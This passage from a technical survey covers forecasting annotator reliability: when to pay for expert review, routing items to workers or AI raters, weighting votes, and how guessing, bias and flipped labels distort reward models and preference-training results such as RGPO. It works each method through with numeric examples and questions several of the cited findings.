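When a forecast gives a judgment a 15% chance of being wrong, the developer can accept the judgment, pay an expert to review it, or ask a second worker. If the forecast arrives before the worker starts, the developer can also send the item to someone else or to an AI rater, meaning a model that makes the same kind of judgment. When several people have already answered, the developer can use forecasts to decide how much each vote counts. If forecasts for one person keep showing a high chance of error, training that person may be cheaper than correcting their errors one by one.

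### When to review

Let p be the probability that the judgment is wrong, L the loss if the error goes uncorrected, r the chance that a review corrects it, and c the cost of the review. Reviewing saves p × L × r on average, so it pays when

p × L × r > c, or p > c / (L × r).

With a $2 review, a $20 loss and a 0.9 chance of correction, the threshold is 2/18, or about 11%.

The worker in the section on testing makes 50 errors in 1,000 judgments. Their average error rate of 5% is below the threshold for review, so a developer who knows only the average will review nothing. The forecast flagged 125 judgments, 24% of them wrong. Reviewing those costs $250 and corrects 27 errors worth $540. Reviewing the other 875 would cost $1,750 and save only $360. The forecast is worth $290 here because it puts some judgments above the threshold. If all its predicted error rates had been between 3% and 8%,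 it would have changed no decisions.

The rule assumes that reviewers never change a correct judgment to a wrong one. If they do this to 5% of correct judgments, the threshold in the example rises to about 16%. The loss from a wrong judgment is harder to estimate than the cost of a review. One wrong preference pair among tens of thousands may do almost no damage, and if the loss were only $2, the review in the example wouldn't be worth its cost even if the judgment were certainly wrong. An error in a small safety evaluation could cost far more than $20.

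A second worker is a cheaper check than the expert. Suppose the second worker costs 50 cents, is right 85% of the time on a two-way question, and errs independently of the first. Suppose also that the developer calls the expert only if the two workers disagree. The table shows the expected cost per judgment, including the loss from remaining errors.

| Chance of error | Accept | Second worker, then expert if they disagree | Expert at once |
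|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.40 | $0.92 | $2.04 |
| 10% | $2.00 | $1.41 | $2.20 |
| 20% | $4.00 | $2.02 | $2.40 |
| 40% | $8.00 | $3.24 | $2.80 |

Accepting the judgment has the lowest expected loss when the forecast probability of error is below about 6%, and going straight to the expert has the lowest above about 29%. Small forecast errors matter little near these boundaries, because the options on either side have nearly the same expected loss there.

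*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies how a language model should share work with a busy pool of experts. It derives a similar threshold that also counts the effect on the experts' queue. It also proves that any algorithm that does well across all such problems must keep collecting some expert labels, even at confidence levels where accepting is the best choice. The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of the number of items, so the checks can become rarer but can't stop. A developer who reviews only the risky judgments has the same problem, because they wouldn't notice if the supposedly safe ones got worse.

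Training saves less when reviewers already catch most errors. Suppose it would cut a worker's error rate from 15% to 10%. If the developer accepts every judgment, that saves $1 per judgment. If experts already review everything this worker does, the cost per judgment falls from $2.30 with review to $2.00 without it. Over 1,000 judgments, training then saves $300 instead of $1,000. It also makes the worker's old record a poor guide to their new accuracy.

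### Withholding uncertain forecasts

A reject option withholds forecasts that are too close to 0.5. Jung and colleagues withheld every forecast within δ of 0.5. With δ = 0.25, the model makes a forecast only when the worker's predicted chance of being right is at least 75% or less than 25%. Coverage, the share of judgments that get a forecast, falls as δ rises.

As δ rose from 0 to 0.25, the accuracy of the time-series forecasts rose from 0.65 to 0.82. That is about what calibrated probabilities should produce, since forecasts of at least 75% or less than 25% should be right at least 75% of the time. Forecasts based on running accuracy didn't improve at all, so the confident ones can't have been calibrated. Short records may be part of the reason, because a worker who is right 60% of the time has a one in six chance of getting at least eight of the first ten right, and would then appear to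 be at least 80% accurate.

Accuracy rises because the model forecasts only the easier judgments, and it is no better at predicting the ones it skips. The researchers scored each worker separately and then averaged the scores, so a worker whose forecasts all fell near one half may have been left out of the average. Jung and Lease report that the later thirteen-feature model still made almost half of its forecasts at δ = 0.2, while the older methods' coverage fell sharply.

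This kind of reject option withholds forecasts that a developer needs when choosing what to review. A judgment with a 50% chance of being wrong is far above the 11% threshold and should go to an expert. A developer who reads a withheld forecast as "no action" will accept some of the worst judgments in the dataset. Withholding makes more sense in routing, where the developer can look for another worker whose judgment can be forecast more confidently.

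### Routing items to the likeliest worker

Jung and Lease simulated routing on 826 pairs of search query and web page from the TREC collection. They assigned a page to a worker if the model predicted that the worker would judge it correctly, then looked up the answer the worker had actually given. When a page was assigned to more than one worker, they took a majority vote.

| Workers per page | Thirteen-feature model | Time-series model | Running accuracy | Random workers |
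|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6% | 60.4% | 56.9% | 55.6% |
| 2 | 81.6% | 61.7% | 58.2% | 57.2% |
| 3 | 88.0% | 64.7% | 60.8% | 58.1% |

Using every answer, an average of about 3.7 per page, gave 59.5%. Two routed workers did much better with 54% as many answers. Choosing workers by running accuracy was only slightly better than choosing them at random.

The result for three workers is hard to reconcile with so few answers per page. If every page had four answers, leaving one out could change the majority only when they split two against two, and dropping one at random would already give the right majority on half of those pages. To rise from 58.1% to 88.0%, at least 60% of the pages would have to be evenly split, and the model would have to drop a wrong answer every time, which a model whose forecasts are right 80% of the time can't do. A few pages with many more answers could account for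 some of the gap. The simulation may also have scored only the pages for which the model found enough workers it expected to be right, in which case the table compares easier pages with all pages. Jung and Lease don't say what happened to the rest. They do say that each page had more than three judgments, but that would make the average at least four, not 3.7.

Even a flawless simulation on logged judgments could overstate the benefit of routing. The model had an expert's answer for every earlier judgment, which a live system might not have. The simulation also treated every worker as available, whereas a live system that prefers the same few people will run out of their time. If the model had learned that errors come in runs on similar pages, routing those pages to different people would break up the runs and remove the pattern it relied on. And on platforms such as Mechanical Turk, as Jung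 and colleagues note, workers usually choose their own tasks.

A live trial could avoid these problems by using the model to assign some items, assigning others at random, and having an expert mark both groups. Any estimate of savings would have to subtract the cost of the gold checks the model relies on.

### Weighting votes

When several people have already answered a two-way question, the developer can give more weight to those with better records. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand, and a worker who is right with probability w votes for A. That vote is w/(1 − w) times as likely if A is correct as if B is. If errors are independent, these ratios multiply across workers, so their logarithms add. Each vote should therefore have the weight

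ln(w / (1 − w)).

A worker who is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41. If five 60% workers disagree with one 90% worker, their combined weight is 2.03, so the 90% worker outweighs them but has only a 54% chance of being right. A sixth 60% worker on their side would reverse the result. If the five had all copied from one person, they would count as a single vote, and the 90% worker would have an 86% chance of being right.

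A worker who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their vote for A counts as evidence for B. A worker with ten right answers out of ten has an estimated accuracy of 100% and therefore an infinite weight. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure reduces the weight to 2.40, but it is still uncertain. For a worker with eight right out of ten, accuracies between 48% and 94% are plausible under a uniform prior, giving weights from just below zero to 2.75.

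Li and Liu prefer a weight proportional to 2w − 1 for two-way questions, because it can't become infinite. The 90% worker then gets a weight of 0.8 and each 60% worker gets 0.2, so the five now win by 1.0 to 0.8. That result is wrong if the accuracies are known exactly, but in practice they rarely are.

Leaving out weak workers can also make the combined answers more accurate. Li and Liu add up the workers' scores, which are (2w − 1)² when a worker's accuracy w is known, and divide by the square root of the number of workers. The 90% worker alone scores 0.64. Adding the five 60% workers lowers the group's score to 0.34, so the rule selects only the 90% worker. In a simulation with 31 workers, 1,000 items and ten gold checks per worker, the rule always selected fewer than ten workers, and their combined answers were more accurate than those of larger groups of top-ranked workers. If accuracies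 were known exactly and each answer were weighted by the log-odds of its worker's accuracy, adding workers could never make the combined answers less accurate.

### Dividing judgments between people and AI raters

A developer with an AI rater can compare the probability that the AI is right about an item with the probability that the available worker would be. If the AI has a 70% chance of being right, it makes sense, leaving cost aside, to ask a worker with an 80% chance but not one with a 65% chance. Most published systems estimate the AI's chance of being right on each item but treat the workers as interchangeable.

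In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people and an AI rater judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini models were accurate. The AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed with its most common verdict. When confidence was 62% or lower, the researchers used the human raters' majority verdict instead.

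| | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI rater | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of human raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI rater, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on sentences where the AI's runs disagreed. Moving 15% of the work to them corrected about 30 more errors than it introduced. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave nearly the best result on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. However, a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

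They then tested nine ways of helping people with the low-confidence sentences. Showing search results and quoted evidence raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the evidence came with the AI's reasoning and verdict, people did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and worse on those it had misjudged, with no significant gain overall. In a later round, the majority vote of raters who saw the evidence was correct on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. The unassisted ratings used for the 89.3% figure came from an earlier round, so practice may explain part of the difference.

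The raters clearly improved with practice. When the researchers later returned to the same pool, unassisted individual accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. The best division of work had changed within one project, and a developer who relied on the first round's records would have underestimated these raters.

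Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, with less encouraging results, in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3% of the items, and the most common answer among three people was right on 62.5%. The people's answer was right and Sonnet's was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so a system that chose the correct answer whenever either was right would have scored 78.0%.

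The researchers tested routing between the two sources under 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and other settings, and for each one counted only the policy that did best on the test items. Even with this favourable selection, the average result was 0.3 percentage points below using the better source alone. The confidence scores were too weak to route items well. Sonnet's stated confidence ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one only 73% of the time, and agreement among the people did so 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

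The differences between the two studies favour Jain and colleagues, who worked on one task with an AI rater built for it. Shi and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult for AI models and fitted their routing rules across several of them. Neither study forecast how well a particular person would do, so neither shows whether individual records would have helped.

Shi and colleagues also found that AI help can make a second opinion less independent. On items that Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time working alone, but only 20.6% when they saw up to three candidate answers from the model. The comparison wasn't controlled, but it fits the earlier finding about showing verdicts. A developer who wants a person to catch the AI's errors should collect the person's answer before showing them the AI's.

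*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) first has a language model label every preference pair. It then trains a reward model on those labels and ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support each label. The labels that the scores contradict most strongly are probably wrong, so the method reverses them automatically. People label the next most doubtful group, and the process repeats with a reward model trained on the corrected data. On one dataset of chatbot conversations and one of summaries, the labels became about as accurate as full human labelling with 6–7% of the human work.

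Accuracy here means agreement with the human labels that came with the datasets, so it can't show whether those labels were right. The method could also miss an error that the language model makes consistently. A reward model trained on such labels will learn the error and strongly agree with the wrong labels, so the affected pairs will be among those that people rarely see. Xu and colleagues have people check a sample from that group, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data.

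### Choosing the person from a few examples

"Learning to defer" methods train a system to decide when to hand an item to a person. They usually need that person's answers to a large training set. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) note that training for several experts typically means asking all of them about every item, and propose asking only some of them about each one. A system trained on particular people may still not suit someone who joins later.

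In *Learning to Defer to a Population*, Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024) instead train a system on many experts so that it can adapt to a new one from a small set of example judgments (50 for traffic signs and everyday photographs, 140 for skin lesions). One version gives more weight to examples that resemble the current item, so it can defer to a generally weak expert on pictures of cars if that expert has judged cars well. The system outperformed a model of the average expert by the widest margin when experts had very different strengths, and the advantage shrank as they became more alike. When it had no examples from an expert, it classified nearly 99% of the items itself.

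These experts were simulated. Each was always right on one category, or on five for traffic signs. On the other categories, each had a fixed chance of giving the right answer and otherwise guessed. Real workers' strengths are rarely so sharply defined. Tailor and colleagues also leave experts who change over time to future work.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a way to defer to experts without training a deferral system. The method gives each item a set of labels that should contain the true one with a chosen probability. If the set has one label, the system accepts it. If it has several, the item usually goes to the expert who has been most accurate at telling those labels apart. On skin lesions, the method used 840 labels per expert, including tuning data, compared with 8,000 for the usual methods.

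This method has little information to use when the task is choosing between two chatbot answers. The set contains either one option or both, and if it contains both, the "most suitable" expert is the one with the best overall record. To find someone good at medical questions, the developer would have to keep separate records by topic, each with fewer checks.

### Costs to the people being forecast

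Excluding a worker unnecessarily may cost them their income, while an unnecessary review costs the developer $2. Suppose a project drops anyone who gets fewer than eight of ten gold checks right. It would drop 18% of workers whose true accuracy is 85% and keep 38% of those whose true accuracy is 70%. If it repeated the test every week, a worker with 85% accuracy would have an 86% chance of failing at least once in ten weeks.

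Borrowing data from other workers makes forecasts more accurate on average, but it can give workers with identical records different forecasts. In the study by Venanzi and colleagues, workers in India were right 68% of the time and workers in the United States 77%. If a developer used those averages as separate starting points, each counted as 20 imaginary judgments, an Indian worker with nine out of ten right would get a forecast of 75% and an American with the same score 81%. With a cut-off at 80%, only the American would keep the job. Using the same starting point for every worker avoids this.

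New workers face a similar problem when a system favours long records, as Li and Liu's selection score does. They get less work because their records are short, so their records stay short. Reserving some items for newcomers helps them and helps the developer find good workers whom the system would otherwise overlook.

Weighting workers by accuracy can reduce a minority's influence without excluding anyone. Suppose three of ten workers hold a defensible view that conflicts with the gold label on a fifth of the items, and each worker's labels match their own view 90% of the time. Measured against the gold labels, the three will score 74% and the other seven 90%. Log-odds weights then give the three only 17% of the vote, even on items where the two groups agree. An 80% cut-off would remove them. If the developer calculates weights only from checks with a definite answer, such as whether a date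 is correct, all ten count equally.

Workers also need a way to challenge the gold labels. Suppose a worker and the gold labels are each right 95% of the time on two-way questions, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, either is equally likely to be wrong, so half of the worker's recorded errors would be mistakes in the gold labels. An appeal that exposes one of these mistakes also corrects the records of everyone else who answered that question.

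A worker can appeal only if they know what they supposedly got wrong. A list of failed checks, with the expected answers and reasons, gives them something to contest or learn from, but it also reveals those checks, so the project must retire them. A falling forecast from a model with thirteen features, several of them versions of the same accuracy measure, gives a worker almost nothing to respond to. A forecast is better used to decide whose work to check more often, since the extra checks either clear the worker or produce specific errors to discuss. Excluding someone should depend on those checks, and it takes about 133 of them to tell a worker who is 90% accurate from one who is 80% accurate.

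All of this requires records that identify people, and researchers don't always tell workers what they keep. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they stored raters' Prolific identifiers with their answers without a privacy notice, an explicit consent procedure or information about withdrawing. They didn't publish the ratings, which protects the raters but makes the results harder for others to check.

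## Using worker reliability in reward models and evaluations

Routing and review deal with judgments one at a time, but most preference judgments end up pooled in a reward model. The formula that links its scores to workers' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Run backwards, it gives the score gap that best fits the choices. If 90% of attentive workers prefer response A to response B, then

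r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.9 / 0.1) = 2.20.

Now suppose the workers attend to only 40% of the items and guess on the rest, as in the attention model of Liu and colleagues. A then wins 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 66%, of the judgments. The responses haven't changed, but the fitted gap between them drops sharply, to ln(0.66 / 0.34), or 0.66.

### What guessing and bias do to pooled scores

The damage depends on which items workers get wrong. If workers guess equally often on every kind of item, all the gaps shrink, and the largest gaps shrink the most.

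| Attentive workers who prefer A | Gap without guessing | Observed preference for A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 54% | 0.16 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 66% | 0.66 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 70% | 0.83 |

If 60% of judgments are guesses, A can never win more than 70% of them, so no fitted gap can exceed 0.85. But given enough data, the better response still wins every direct comparison, so the smaller gaps do no harm when picking the best of several answers. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps, because developers usually balance the reward against a penalty for moving too far from the original model. If all the gaps shrink by the same proportion, a developer can roughly offset this by weakening the penalty.

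Guessing is more likely to change the order of responses that workers never compare directly. Suppose X leads C by 4.4 points in a direct comparison, while Y leads B by 1.5 and B leads C by 2.2. X should then rank 0.7 points above Y. If 60% of the labels are guesses, X's fitted lead over C is 0.82, but Y's fitted lead over B and B's over C add up to 1.18, so Y ranks above X.

Guessing is harder to correct when it is concentrated on one kind of item. Suppose workers read everyday answers carefully but attend to only 40% of medical ones. A 90% preference then produces a score difference of 2.20 points on everyday items and 0.66 on medical ones. Suppose also that an answer becomes friendlier but less accurate, and that attentive workers would care equally about both changes. The reward model may score the new version about 1.5 points higher. Rescaling all the scores doesn't help, because the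 two kinds of item need different corrections.

A systematic preference can reverse the order of two responses. If a short, correct response deserves a lead of 1 point, but workers treat extra length as worth 1.5 points, 62% of them will choose the longer response. More judgments will only make the reward model's wrong ranking more certain. A biased minority can also reverse the order. If length is worth 3 points to them and nothing to everyone else, the longer response wins most judgments once they make up 38% of the workforce.

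### How trained models respond to wrong labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) measured the effect of evenly spread errors. It trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset from Anthropic, after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in up to half of the pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. That adds as much noise as guessing on 20% of the items, since half of all guesses are right.

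The score gaps were more sensitive to wrong labels than accuracy was. DeBERTa's average gap halved when 16% of the labels were wrong, and Gemma-2-2B's halved at 33%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, every gap should have halved by the time 25% of the labels were wrong, so Gemma's scores weren't simply following the workers' choices. A developer who monitors accuracy alone would miss most of this change.

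In the experiment, 11% of preferences also flipped at 10% corruption. If that means the model's preference changed on 11% of the test pairs, about 6% went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. A model trained on pure noise ordered responses by length rather than scoring them at random. Where workers guess on nearly everything, the reward model may therefore rank responses by length even if no worker used length to choose between them.

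*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded judgments, such as "slightly better", and replaced some of them with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when 25% of the labels were random, and to 75.7% when 50% were. Systematic shifts in the grades did less harm, leaving accuracy between 80.8% and 84.6%. These shifts represent workers who use the scale differently, a milder problem than workers who prefer the wrong kind of answer.

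These experiments probably understate the harm from real errors, because they spread the noise evenly. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) argues that the chance of a flipped label depends on the content and on how the two responses compare, and it estimates that chance for each pair. This correction needs no worker identities, but it does not distinguish errors caused by hard items from errors caused by careless workers.

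*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.6% of labels are wrong in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a dataset of preferences taken from Reddit. If 39% of HH-RLHF's labels were wrong at random, no model could match more than about 61% of them. Yet DeBERTa stayed above 61% accuracy even after the experimenters swapped another 30% of its training labels. If its test pairs came from the same dataset, either the estimate is too high or many of the errors follow a pattern that a model can learn.

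A pattern of that kind may also explain a strange result in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026). In two simulated robot-hand tasks, people's preferences contradicted the task's true reward in 55% and 60% of pairs. The researchers attribute this to noise, but random guessing would produce only about 50%. Unless there were very few pairs, people were probably judging by some other standard, such as how natural the movement looked.

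### Giving each worker a parameter

A per-worker reward model adds a term for who made the choice. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) sets out two versions from earlier work on ranking. With g for the score gap r(A) − r(B) and σ for the logistic function, worker k prefers A with probability

σ(β_k g) in the temperature version, or

q_k σ(g) + (1 − q_k) σ(−g) in the flip version.

In the temperature version, β_k measures how sensitive the worker is to quality, like θ in Liu and colleagues' study of gold checks. In the flip version, the worker reports their preference with probability q_k and the opposite otherwise. This is equivalent to the attention model, with q = (1 + η)/2. Workers who attend to 40% of items have q = 0.7, and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 is again 66%.

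*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the scores and the workers' β values together, without gold labels. The procedure alternates between two steps. One estimates each worker's β from how consistently the worker chose the item with the higher provisional score. The other uses those estimates to refit the scores, giving more weight to the more sensitive workers. A worker who picks the higher-scoring item in 66% of pairs whose scores differ by 2.20 gets a β of 0.30.

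The estimates also help in choosing which workers to ask. On close pairs, the information in a judgment is proportional to β², so one judgment from a worker with β = 1 gives about as much information as four from a worker with β = 0.5. For medical pairs, paying an attentive worker is safer than correcting an inattentive worker's answers, because the correction assumes that the model of inattention is right.

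Doubling every score and halving every β leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the choices alone can't determine the absolute size of either. Shejole and colleagues deal with this by fixing the spread of the scores. Their method can then find that one worker is twice as sensitive as another, but not how careful the better one is. If every worker has a β of 0.3, the method treats them all as equally reliable and corrects nothing.

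As with the Dawid and Skene model, reversing everything fits the data equally well. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* points out that an AI system trained on the reversed scores would pursue the opposite of what people wanted.

The method also requires a record of who made each judgment and a connection between the items that different workers judge. The most direct connection is to have several workers judge the same pair. A reward model can also link different pairs because it predicts scores from the text, but only if it has learned to score similar text from other people's judgments. If one worker judges all the pairs about tax law and nothing else, nobody can tell from the choices whether that worker is guessing or the options in each pair are close in quality.

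### Weighting the training loss

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* proposes a simpler remedy, a reliability-weighted training loss. The reliability score can combine up to four kinds of consistency: over time, across different wordings, across different orders and across related items. A worker who scores 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 on these gets 0.81 if the developer averages them, but 0.5 if the developer takes the lowest.

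Weights work best when good and bad workers judge the same items. Suppose attentive workers and pure guessers each supply half of the judgments on a pair where 90% of attentive workers would prefer A. Pooling the judgments gives a 70% preference for A and a reward gap of 0.85. Giving the guessers a weight of 0.2 raises the gap to 1.61. A temperature model that correctly gives them a β of zero recovers the attentive workers' gap of 2.20.

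But if the inattentive workers judge all the medical pairs, a lower weight only makes those pairs count for less. A still wins 66% of them, so the fitted gap stays near 0.66. A per-worker parameter could restore the gap to 2.20, provided the same workers also judged other items and were equally inattentive there.

### Unreliable workers and unusual tastes

A careful worker may strongly prefer brief answers in a workforce that likes detail. If this worker chooses the higher-scoring response in half of the pairs, their estimated β is zero, the same as for someone who flips a coin, and the model gives no weight to their judgments.

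Repeated pairs can separate the two workers, because only the careful one will be consistent. A developer could also model the taste. Shejole and colleagues describe an earlier method, FactorBT, that models each worker's sensitivity to features such as an item's position on the screen. Adding length as another feature would show that our worker's choices follow a rule.

Neither approach can show whether the rule is acceptable, because that depends on the worker's role. If a worker has judged only a few pairs, and none of them twice, we also can't tell from the data whether the worker has unusual tastes or is guessing.

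Methods that learn reliability during training have the same problem. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of the 227 workers behind the MultiPref dataset. Some workers ended up with low scores even when the method started from an expected reliability of 95% or 99%. Their labels conflicted with what the model had learned, which could reflect careless work or a consistent minority view. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), which estimates reliability separately for each worker and kind of emotional judgment, cautions that its estimates aren't independent measures of accuracy.

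### Reliability-aware training on MultiPref and HelpSteer2

Huang and colleagues ran the fullest test of using worker reliability in language-model training. Their method, RGPO, starts with the three-verdict Dawid and Skene tables described earlier. It keeps the most probable verdict on each pair, drops the pairs it classifies as ties, and weights each remaining pair based on how much the reliable workers agree.

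To calculate the weight, they ignore votes for a tie and let P be the reliability-weighted share of the other votes that went to A. The agreement score is

s = 1 + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P),

which is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. The weight is ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), with λ = 1 as the default. MultiPref has four judgments for each of its 10,461 pairs. If the four workers are equally reliable, a 4–0 vote gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 vote 0.59 and a 2–2 vote 0.50. A unanimous pair therefore counts only one and a half times as much as a 3–1 pair.

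Estimated reliability averaged 0.65 on MultiPref, with most workers between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that some workers scored below 0.4 mainly because they had judged very few pairs, which made their estimates unstable. The researchers used no prior to pull these estimates towards the average. The score also averages over the three verdicts, one of which is a tie, so a worker who always identifies the better response but never calls a tie can't score above 0.67.

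The six positions in HelpSteer2's annotation lists, which stood in for workers, had reliabilities from 0.48 to 0.70. The first three positions also had higher scores, which could reflect different groups of people or how someone sorted the list.

Huang and colleagues then trained two language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with direct preference optimization (DPO) and two similar methods, SimPO and IPO. DPO learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, automatic benchmarks that measure how often a model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. Each cell below gives the win rate in percent, first without RGPO and then with it. The AlpacaEval figures are adjusted for answer length.

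| Training data and method | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
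| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |

Including the unadjusted AlpacaEval scores, RGPO raised 32 of 36 results and lowered the other four. Huang and colleagues report that 15 of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. The largest gains came in a training run that had gone badly wrong. Training Llama with SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut its Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%. With RGPO the score was 26.1%, still lower than before the training.

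The direction of the results is encouraging, but the size of the gains is hard to trust. When the researchers varied λ in the DPO experiment on MultiPref, Llama scored 36.4% on AlpacaEval with λ = 2.5 and 39.1% with λ = 3. Those settings give almost identical weights, yet the scores differ by about as much as the gain from RGPO. The paper lists a single random seed, so much of a 3-point difference may be due to chance in the training run.

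It is also unclear whether the improvement came from knowing the workers' reliability. RGPO classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% for the ordinary vote, and so trained on 19% fewer pairs. Training was also about 19% faster, which Huang and colleagues present as an efficiency gain. Removing the pair weights lowered DPO's score by only about one point on each benchmark. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new labels and the dropped pairs, and a developer can drop pairs that split the workers without knowing who cast each vote.

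Huang and colleagues compared RGPO with a filter based on the workers' own stated confidence. The filter did worse on AlpacaEval and slightly worse on Arena-Hard, but it removed only 4% of the judgments. A closer test would have dropped as many pairs as RGPO did, choosing those on which workers were most evenly split. RGPO also produced gains on HelpSteer2, where it had no real worker identities to use, which suggests that its gains may not come from modelling individual workers.

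### Small gains and null results elsewhere

Shejole and colleagues tested their method on two datasets with known right answers. In one, 4,091 workers judged which of two people in photographs was older, making 250,249 comparisons. In the other, 624 workers judged which of two passages was harder to read, making 11,763 comparisons.

| Method | Photographs | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley–Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
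| Flip version (Crowd-BT) | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| Temperature version (Shejole and colleagues) | 79.21% | 69.59% |

On the photographs, modelling 4,091 workers raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. The people who collected the data had already removed workers who failed gold checks with large age differences, so probably few guessers remained. On the passages, the gain was larger, up to 2 points, though each worker had made only about 19 comparisons.

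The methods' results diverged when the researchers added artificial spammers to the photograph data. Some spammers chose at random, some always picked the same side and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. As their share of the workforce rose to 44%, the pooled model's ranking got much worse, while models with a parameter for each worker held up best. A per-worker model is therefore most useful as a safeguard in case screening fails to remove such workers.

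The method's mathematical guarantee covers easier conditions than these. It requires the number of comparisons to be at least on the order of the number of workers times the number of items. For the photographs, that is 37 million, about 150 times as many as the dataset contains. The guarantee also assumes scores within 0.1 of zero, which means even a perfect worker would prefer the better item at most 55% of the time.

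Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for how people use a rating scale instead of how often they err. For PRISM's 100-point ratings, the model is

worker's score = a × reward + b + noise.

The slope a measures how widely the worker spreads their scores, and b measures how generous the worker is. Raj uses partial pooling to estimate both for each of 1,394 workers.

| Prediction of a worker's score | Typical error, in points |
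|---|---|
| Same line for every worker | 25.5 |
| Separate line for each worker | 23.7 |
| Separate lines pulled towards the average | 23.3 |

Partial pooling reduces the error by 8.6%, or by 7.6% when it is fitted to earlier ratings and used to predict later ones. It starts to help once a worker has given about five ratings, whereas fitting a separate line for each worker takes about 20. With about three ratings per worker, it does worse than a single line for everyone. It makes predictions worse for 28% of workers.

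Most of this improvement does not apply to preference pairs. Correcting generosity alone reduces the error by 7.5%, but the generosity term b cancels out when we subtract one of a worker's scores from another. Raj also proves that the correction can't change which response a worker is predicted to prefer, as long as its slope is positive, and accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with or without it. The slope can still change the predicted probability of that preference. The average Bradley–Terry loss fell by 5.7%, but a minority of workers accounted for the gain and the median change was close to zero.

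Raj reports larger benefits when the corrected reward is used to train models. In a reinforcement learning test, training on the uncorrected reward collapsed as the model moved away from its starting point, but training on the corrected reward did not. Raj also used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and trained new models on them, which raised accuracy on unseen workers' choices by 9 and 13 points. However, the corrected scores rank a worker's two responses in the same order as the original scores, so relabelling with the original scores might have worked just as well.

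The method also has clear failures. On MultiPref, where workers choose between responses instead of scoring them, Raj's formula predicted an 18% reduction in error, but the actual reduction was 0.5%. In another experiment, which grouped HelpSteer2 scores by prompt instead of by worker, the error more than doubled for two of the four language models he tried.

### Win rates that change with the workers

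Human evaluations usually report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which workers prefer one model's answer to a rival's. Suppose workers prefer a model 70% of the time when they pay attention and guess otherwise. In March, they pay attention to 90% of the comparisons, so the model's win rate is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 68%. In April, the developer hires less careful workers, who pay attention to only half, and the win rate falls to 60%. With 1,000 comparisons in each month, a drop this large would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the developer may look for a fault in the model even though it hasn't changed.

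If the developer knows from repeated items or gold checks that April's workers attended to half of the comparisons, the corrected win rate is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 70% again. Guessing only moves a win rate towards 50%, so it can make a lead look smaller but can't turn it into a loss.

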